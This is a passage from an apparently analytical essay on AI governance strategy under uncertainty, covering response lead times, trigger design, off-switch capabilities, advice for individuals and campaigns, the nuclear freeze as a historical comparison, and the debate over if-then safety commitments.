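Planners can test a strategy only against futures they have thought of, and that list can be badly unbalanced. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used to plan for national emergencies, 12 involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues' grid makes such a bias easier to see, because anyone can inspect the features they chose, but it can't reveal a feature they never considered. Even when the scenarios are unweighted, a kind of crisis that appears more often in the library will have more influence on the result.

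Mogensen and Thorstad discuss the argument that a plan that does acceptably well in every future on the list might also be more likely to avoid disaster in a future that isn't on it. They aren't sure that they endorse this argument, and there are historical examples for and against it. Post-quantum encryption protected against a threat its designers hadn't foreseen. But Britain's influenza plan, which relied on an assumption about how people spread disease, failed against a disease not very different from influenza.

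RAND analysts call such an assumption *load-bearing*, because the plan fails if the assumption is wrong. Someone checking an AI plan can look for load-bearing assumptions without imagining every way they might fail. One of Plan A's is that regulators can slow progress in training methods. This check won't remove cluelessness about an action's total effects, but it can stop people from relying on an assumption they could have known was doubtful.

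### Is there time to adapt?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review of how reliable AI forecasts are. Language models drafted most of it, and the researchers checked it. They consider trends in computing power and investment fairly robust signals, but give predictions of specific dates their lowest rating. In the latest large survey they cite, the median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047. Some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

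One approach is to sort policies by how much they depend on when powerful AI arrives. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test models are useful on any timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense mainly if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense mainly if it isn't. Safety rules should take effect when a model first shows a dangerous ability, because waiting until companies sell the model would be too late. Help for workers can begin once jobs are lost, but governments have to build the programmes years earlier.

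Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations might not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines prove right. Adaptive pathways work well when people can respond faster than the problem grows. AI policymakers may have months to respond, rather than the decades the Thames planners had.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. If this grows by a factor of *g* each year and a government needs *L* years to respond, the latest safe signal is at

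dangerous level ÷ gᴸ

In Anthropic's example, growth was 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double speed. The table shows how far towards the dangerous level AI could get before the government had to start responding.

| Time needed to respond | 9-fold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 3.7% | 0.14% |
| 6 months | 33% | 11% |
| 1 month | 83% | 69% |

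Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. At the faster rate, Congress would have to pass the act when models had less than a five-hundredth of the dangerous amount of effective computing power. Few politicians would see a reason to act that early. A government that could respond in a month could wait for much better evidence.

If progress is fast, governments therefore have to do the slow work before the signal comes. They can pass the law, appoint the officials, install the monitoring equipment and rehearse, so that only the final order remains to be given. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend starting immediately with whatever people can do quickly. None of this helps if the dangerous step takes less time than the fastest possible response.

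### What if the signals are ambiguous?

People may also disagree about whether a signal has arrived, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that stricter controls on governments' own use of AI take effect automatically once certain abilities or incidents appear. Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about automatic triggers. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, without any single result changing policy much. They would use explicit triggers to make officials reconsider their assumptions, but let them decide then how to respond.

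Officials who only have to reconsider can always decide to do nothing. An automatic trigger prevents this, but it may force a damaging response to a false alarm, and people who expect this will try to weaken the trigger beforehand. A reasonable compromise is to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence could automatically lead to closer monitoring and outside tests, which do little harm if the alarm is false, while a shutdown would require stronger evidence.

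The expensive decisions are still vulnerable to doubt. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to give too little. A registry of planned responses could reduce doubts about what others will do, though it wouldn't show where the danger begins.

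### Can a compromise survive the worst case?

Preparation does reasonably well in two of the worked example's futures and badly in the third. Someone who cares mainly about irreversible failure may see the method as a way of talking people into half measures. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues supports this worry. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities they rated are each necessary for the response to succeed. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, its chance of having all of them would be only 0.9¹², or 28%.

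A robust plan can still include drastic measures. The researchers found a short list of abilities that only the very worst scenarios required. These were the abilities to contain dangerous models, the places people use them, and the computing power and infrastructure behind them. Together, they are close to MIRI's off-switch. People who want a halt now and people who want one only in an emergency could both support building it.

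They would still disagree about whether anyone would use it in time. Suppose that in the worst future, the loss is 20 if the trigger works, the same as with an early halt, and 100 if it fails. Preparation's loss of 60 then means the trigger has an even chance of working. Preparation becomes the minimax regret choice once its loss in that future falls below 55, which requires the trigger to work more than about 56% of the time. Anyone who recommends preparation over a halt on these numbers has to explain why a government that won't stop AI development today would be more likely than not to stop it after a warning.

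## What follows for individuals and movements?

A government can commission studies before it chooses between a halt and preparation. Most people who worry about AI have only a vote, some money, a few free evenings or a career, and they have to decide how to use these while researchers still disagree about whether anyone can solve alignment in time. If they wait for researchers to agree, they may be too late to help.

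### What organisations advise people to do

MIRI mainly asks the public to talk to others about the danger, preferably in ways that reach many people at once, such as a podcast. For people choosing a career, it favours policy work that helps governments install an off-switch. It ranks information security lower, but notes that an off-switch works better if nobody has already stolen the model. It expects little from alignment research in the short run and worries that such work often makes AI more capable. It also suggests research on enhancing human intelligence, so that cleverer people could work on alignment, though it calls this a long shot.

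*What you can do about AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published after its first scenario in 2025, urged people to act with urgency but not certainty. It listed several kinds of useful work, including policy research, technical research, journalism, information security and running organisations. Project members' median forecasts for AGI then ranged from 2028 to 2032, so the piece suggested that anyone who couldn't help immediately consider preparing to help later. The project's forecast timelines are much shorter now, so people who trust them have less reason to spend years preparing.

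Qureshi (2026) interviewed Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Todd plans around three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and doesn't think everyone should bet on the earliest AGI date. A new graduate, for example, may first have to build the influence that a senior official already has. Todd says many organisations working on AI risk are short of managers, accountants and communicators, so people without a technical background can help.

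He advises people who don't want to change careers to donate, spread accurate ideas about AI, and build political support for a pause. As an example of what donors could fund, he says METR has about 30 promising projects but only enough staff to take on one or two each quarter. At that rate, METR would need roughly four to seven and a half years to get through them all. Donations would shorten that time only if METR could find suitable people to hire.

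Some of this advice is useful only if a particular solution is right, while some would help under almost any of them.

| Advice | When it helps |
|---|---|
| Lobby for an international pause | Governments could agree on a pause and enforce it |
| Do alignment research | The methods arrive in time, and do more good than any speed-up they cause |
| Protect AI models from theft | Thieves would otherwise get them, whether or not there is a pause |
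| Help people understand AI | People who understand the danger make better decisions |
| Build skills in management, policy or communication | There is still time to use them |
| Be honest and cooperative | Nearly always |

Even the more general advice can go wrong. The AI Futures Project recommends *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence is close and that the United States must stay ahead of China. But the group warns that he says too little about international coordination and the difficulty of alignment. Someone who learned only that superintelligence would be powerful might reasonably want their own country to build it first. Campaigners who want to raise public understanding therefore have to explain both how capable AI could become and why people might lose control of it.

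Honesty is the safest item on the list. MIRI warns that manipulation is much more likely to backfire than to help, and the AI Futures Project tells people not to do anything that seems very bad on common-sense ethical views, however urgent the situation. Being honest about uncertainty also lets campaigners change their minds about the remedy and still be believed, which is harder if they exaggerated to win support for the first one.

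### Two mistakes about uncertainty

MIRI warns against assuming that doing nothing is best when the situation is uncertain. Doing nothing leaves the decision to those already building AI, and there is no more reason to expect a good outcome from that than from acting. This is a reason not to treat inaction as the safe default, but it doesn't support any particular action.

MIRI also warns against the opposite mistake, which is to reason that "Something must be done, and this is something, so this must be done." This reasoning would justify any action, including both subsidising AI companies and closing them. Anyone proposing an action has to explain what it would change and why the same time and money wouldn't do more good elsewhere.

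The planned *March to Stop Superintelligence*, described on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows what taking the second warning seriously might involve. The organisers want to march in Washington but think a small march could send the wrong message, so they ask people to promise to come only if 100,000 others do. If the pledges fall short, they will try other strategies. The site has shown 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target, so without this condition the organisers might have held the small march they wanted to avoid.

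### Do specific demands help a movement?

The march has one demand, an international treaty banning superintelligence. By contrast, the AI Futures Project described several changes it wanted. Governments would regularly interview researchers at AI companies. Companies would publish detailed arguments that their systems were safe, and hold back if the arguments were weak. Monitoring would stop a chief executive or president from using AI to seize power. The United States and China would coordinate, with inspectors checking on both.

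A single demand is easier to explain and remember, and voters can see whether a politician supports it. A longer list can attract more groups and leaves the movement with something else to ask for if one item fails.

*The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), by the sociologist William Gamson, compared 53 American protest groups that began between 1800 and 1945. Groups that concentrated on a single issue tended to do better than those with several. Groups that wanted to replace their opponents, rather than change what their opponents did, nearly always failed. But Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and found little sign that groups' organisation or tactics affected their success. He found that groups that didn't try to replace their opponents usually won something eventually, often during a national crisis. This fits Milton Friedman's view that crises make it possible for ideas prepared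 in advance to be adopted.

In a study published in 2000, Daniel Cress and David Snow followed 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. The organisations that clearly explained both the problem and the remedy generally achieved more, provided they were also stable enough to keep going. An organisation can make more than one specific demand, such as a shelter and a seat on a city board.

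This is only modest support for making specific demands, because the groups in Cress and Snow's study wanted things that city officials already knew how to provide. A city can open a shelter and see whether people sleep there. People asking for an AI treaty have no comparable test of whether it would work, and they need several governments to agree to it.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign is a closer comparison. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wrote an appeal asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Arms control had usually involved complicated comparisons of warheads and launchers, but anyone could understand a proposal that both sides stop.

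Support grew quickly. About a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982, and voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it that year. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

But the resolution wasn't binding, and members had added a provision that would end the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a reasonable time. Later that month, the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze. American missiles began arriving in Europe in the autumn, and in 1984 President Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze.

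The governments never agreed to the freeze, though the campaign may have affected policy in other ways. Reagan took a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union in early 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze on those weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives peace campaigners much of the credit. Others put more weight on Gorbachev's decisions or on the American military build-up, and these causes are hard to separate.

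The nuclear freeze campaign's simple demand helped it grow but was also easy to weaken. Reagan backed a rival resolution that called for a freeze only after both sides had reduced their arsenals to equal and much lower levels, which let him support a "freeze" while he continued to build weapons. Members of Congress could also vote for a freeze and then for the MX missile.

### What do campaigns against superintelligence ask for?

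Today's AI campaigns make similar but not identical demands. MIRI wants "an urgent, international pause on frontier AI development" and asks people to contact their representatives. In *How You Can Help*, ControlAI calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and offers tools for contacting lawmakers in one to three minutes, as well as small tasks for people who can spare five minutes a week. In *Nationwide Action Workshop*, PauseAI US describes its goal as a global, indefinite pause aimed at superhuman AI.

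A ban on superintelligence would let a company train its next model as long as nobody expected that model to be superintelligent, while a pause on frontier development would not. So a politician could endorse the ban without doing anything to slow the companies this year, much as members of Congress endorsed the nuclear freeze and still voted to fund the MX missile. A frontier pause is harder to support in name only, but people would start missing out on the benefits of better AI sooner, and the pause will probably attract fewer supporters.

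Campaigners could ask for the ban in public and propose a specific first step to legislators, such as a limit on training. They could then judge politicians by their votes on that step. If the limit proved badly chosen, campaigners could revise it and still demand the ban.

MIRI also thinks advocating one sensible policy isn't enough. It expects AI to develop in surprising ways, so decision makers will need to understand the problem well enough to respond to things campaigners didn't foresee. It prefers a large coalition with support from several parties and countries to a small, passionate one. Such a coalition will include people who oppose superintelligence for different reasons, and they may split when governments start negotiating details. The freeze campaign had this problem too, because some supporters saw the freeze as a first step towards disarmament and others only wanted to stop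 the arms race.

### Did the safety field bet too much on conditional commitments?

In 2023, people worried about AI disagreed about whether to ask governments to slow development immediately or to ask companies for if-then commitments that would take effect once AI became dangerous. Under the second approach, groups such as METR and Apollo Research would develop tests to show when a model was dangerous, and people in companies and governments would write rules that depended on the results. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind LessWrong, favored slowing development immediately. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, he argued that the safety field had wasted a huge amount of effort on if-then commitments, which he estimated had taken about 60% of its talent and funding.

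Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the tests were supposed to trigger "if-then" commitments, and that the field now knows such commitments don't work. He thinks a company that makes a sacrifice to take a stand now deserves more faith than one that promises to do so later.

Others disputed Habryka's estimate. One participant said it was too high, because many researchers had worked on understanding or reducing misalignment, and METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier. Holden Karnofsky said that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments, that evaluations were useful without them, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither.

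Beth Barnes, who leads METR, said that only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. A critic replied with the names of 14 people who had been around the field for years. The counts differed partly because Barnes had left out grantmakers, students and people in policy. Habryka thought Barnes's narrower count measured the wrong thing, because he considered people with general and communication skills more valuable than technical researchers.

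The 60% figure was only an impression, and Habryka's other estimates don't fit it very well. He guessed that almost half of the field's safety talent worked at Anthropic, and at first he said that most of the company's safety work was oriented around its scaling policy. When Karnofsky objected, he lowered that share to 15 to 20%. That would be only 7.5 to 10% of the field's talent, so everyone outside Anthropic would have had to work on the same strategy for the total to reach 60%. This doesn't refute him, because his figure also included funding and he may have meant to leave the companies out, but it is a reason not to quote the figure as a measurement.

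It is even harder to say what the same people would have achieved otherwise. Karnofsky argued that campaigns to slow AI down had made roughly no progress, while California's safety law and the EU's code of practice included significant elements of the conditional approach. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a later one, because researchers would have lost chances to study more capable models and the world would have been hardly any safer.

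Habryka answered that he had never proposed spending the effort on a pause in 2023. He had meant measures such as making companies liable for harm, taxing chips and stopping new data centres, and he wanted people to tell policymakers plainly that AI might cause extinction. Karnofsky objected that Habryka was unfairly comparing a broad collection of policies with one narrow programme. This is a good objection, because a broad category will nearly always contain something that worked.

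Events later in 2026 gave both sides some support. The main bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, which is closer to what Habryka wanted than company promises were. But officials would use evaluations to decide which models to block. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models also helped change forecasts, even though Anthropic's promise to pause was no longer in force. The work on evaluations therefore kept some of its value after the commitments failed, more than the years spent negotiating the commitments' wording did.

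Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees some benefit even in the failure. Precise conditional rules worked badly partly because sensible thresholds were extremely hard to specify years ahead. He thinks it was better to learn this from a voluntary policy than from a law that governments would have found difficult to change. That is a reason to try several approaches on a small scale, but it doesn't justify putting most of a field's effort into one of them before anyone knows the result.

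### What did governance researchers favour?

Surveys from those years help explain why evaluations were so popular. Luke Muehlhauser, who asked in 2013 whether anyone could know what to do about AI, later worked at Open Philanthropy, where he funded work on AI governance. In 2021 he wrote that the field still had little agreement about *intermediate goals*, meaning steps that might make a good outcome more likely, such as better security at AI companies. It often wasn't clear whether a step would do more good than harm.

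In late 2022, Michael Aird and Max Räuker of the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a survey to 229 people who knew the field, asking how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals. 107 people replied. The length of the list gives some idea of how unsettled the question was.

Jonas Schuett and colleagues found much more agreement about what companies should do when they surveyed experts in 2023 on 50 possible safety practices for companies trying to build AGI. Of the 92 experts they contacted, 51 replied, and 98% of respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, restrict how people use it, and have people try to break its safeguards.

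This was strong support for evaluations just before companies began to adopt if-then commitments. But the experts didn't have to choose between the practices, and someone can think all 50 are worthwhile without knowing which one most needs another researcher. Many of the experts had probably also read the same arguments, so their 98% agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion independently.

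It would be more useful to ask people how they would divide a hundred new researchers among the goals, given the number already working on each. Todd's report that organisations lack managers and communicators is closer to this, because it concerns what they need more of. But employers can only report what would help with their own plans, which may not be worth pursuing.

### How to divide effort

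People trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have reason to spread their effort across different approaches, because additional work on one approach usually achieves less and less. The first ten people on a neglected problem may make more difference than the next hundred. Investors, by contrast, diversify mainly because they dislike large losses.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a movement can work on a treaty or on safety research inside companies. The treaty work helps only if governments become willing to act, and the research helps only if they don't. If the movement puts all its effort into the right one, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Returns diminish, so a quarter of the effort achieves half as much. With *p* for the chance that governments become willing and *x* for the share of effort spent on the treaty, the expected reduction in risk is

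10 × [p × √x + (1 − p) × √(1 − x)]

| Division of effort | If *p* is 30% | If *p* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All on research | 7.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 16% on the treaty, 84% on research | 7.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Half on each | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
| All on the treaty | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |

If governments have a 30% chance of becoming willing, the best plan is to spend about 16% of the effort on the treaty. But if the chance is really 60%, an even split does better. It gives 7.1 points whatever the chance is, so it appeals to people who can't agree on a forecast. Without diminishing returns, the movement would do best by putting everything into whichever approach was more likely to help.

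The best choice for one person also depends on what others are doing. Suppose *p* is 30% and only 5% of the movement works on the treaty. Moving another 1% of the effort there would gain about 0.064 points from the treaty and lose about 0.036 from research. A newcomer would therefore do nearly twice as much good by joining the treaty campaign, even though research is more than twice as likely to be the approach that helps. The movement can get the benefits of a portfolio while each person specialises in one approach.

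The same is true of organisations. When 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AI, it described this as "taking a bet" that might not pay off. Other organisations still work on the problems it now gives less attention. The danger is that many organisations will make the same bet because they trust the same few people, and this was the more serious part of Habryka's complaint.

Some work has increasing returns at first. A march of 100,000 people may achieve far more than ten marches of 10,000, so a movement that splits its supporters among many small campaigns could end up with none large enough to matter. Spreading effort across a portfolio makes more sense for research projects than for mass demonstrations.

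Approaches can also interfere with each other. In the table, the best split at 30% beats putting everything into research by only 0.6 points. If the treaty campaign made companies less willing to work with safety researchers, and this lowered the split's result by more than 0.6 points, the movement would do better to concentrate on research. Cappelen and colleagues similarly warn in *AI Survival Stories* that preventing an accident might make a ban less likely.

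This may already have happened with if-then commitments. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that people had used Anthropic's commitments to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to stricter regulation. Thomas replied that the commitments were meant to make such rules easier to pass by showing that they worked in companies, and asked how the commitments had made regulation less likely. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

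Campaigners can reduce this kind of conflict without agreeing on a single solution or believing that each other's approaches will succeed. Someone who negotiates a voluntary safeguard can tell legislators that it is no substitute for a law. Someone who wants a halt can support outside testing of the models that companies build in the meantime.
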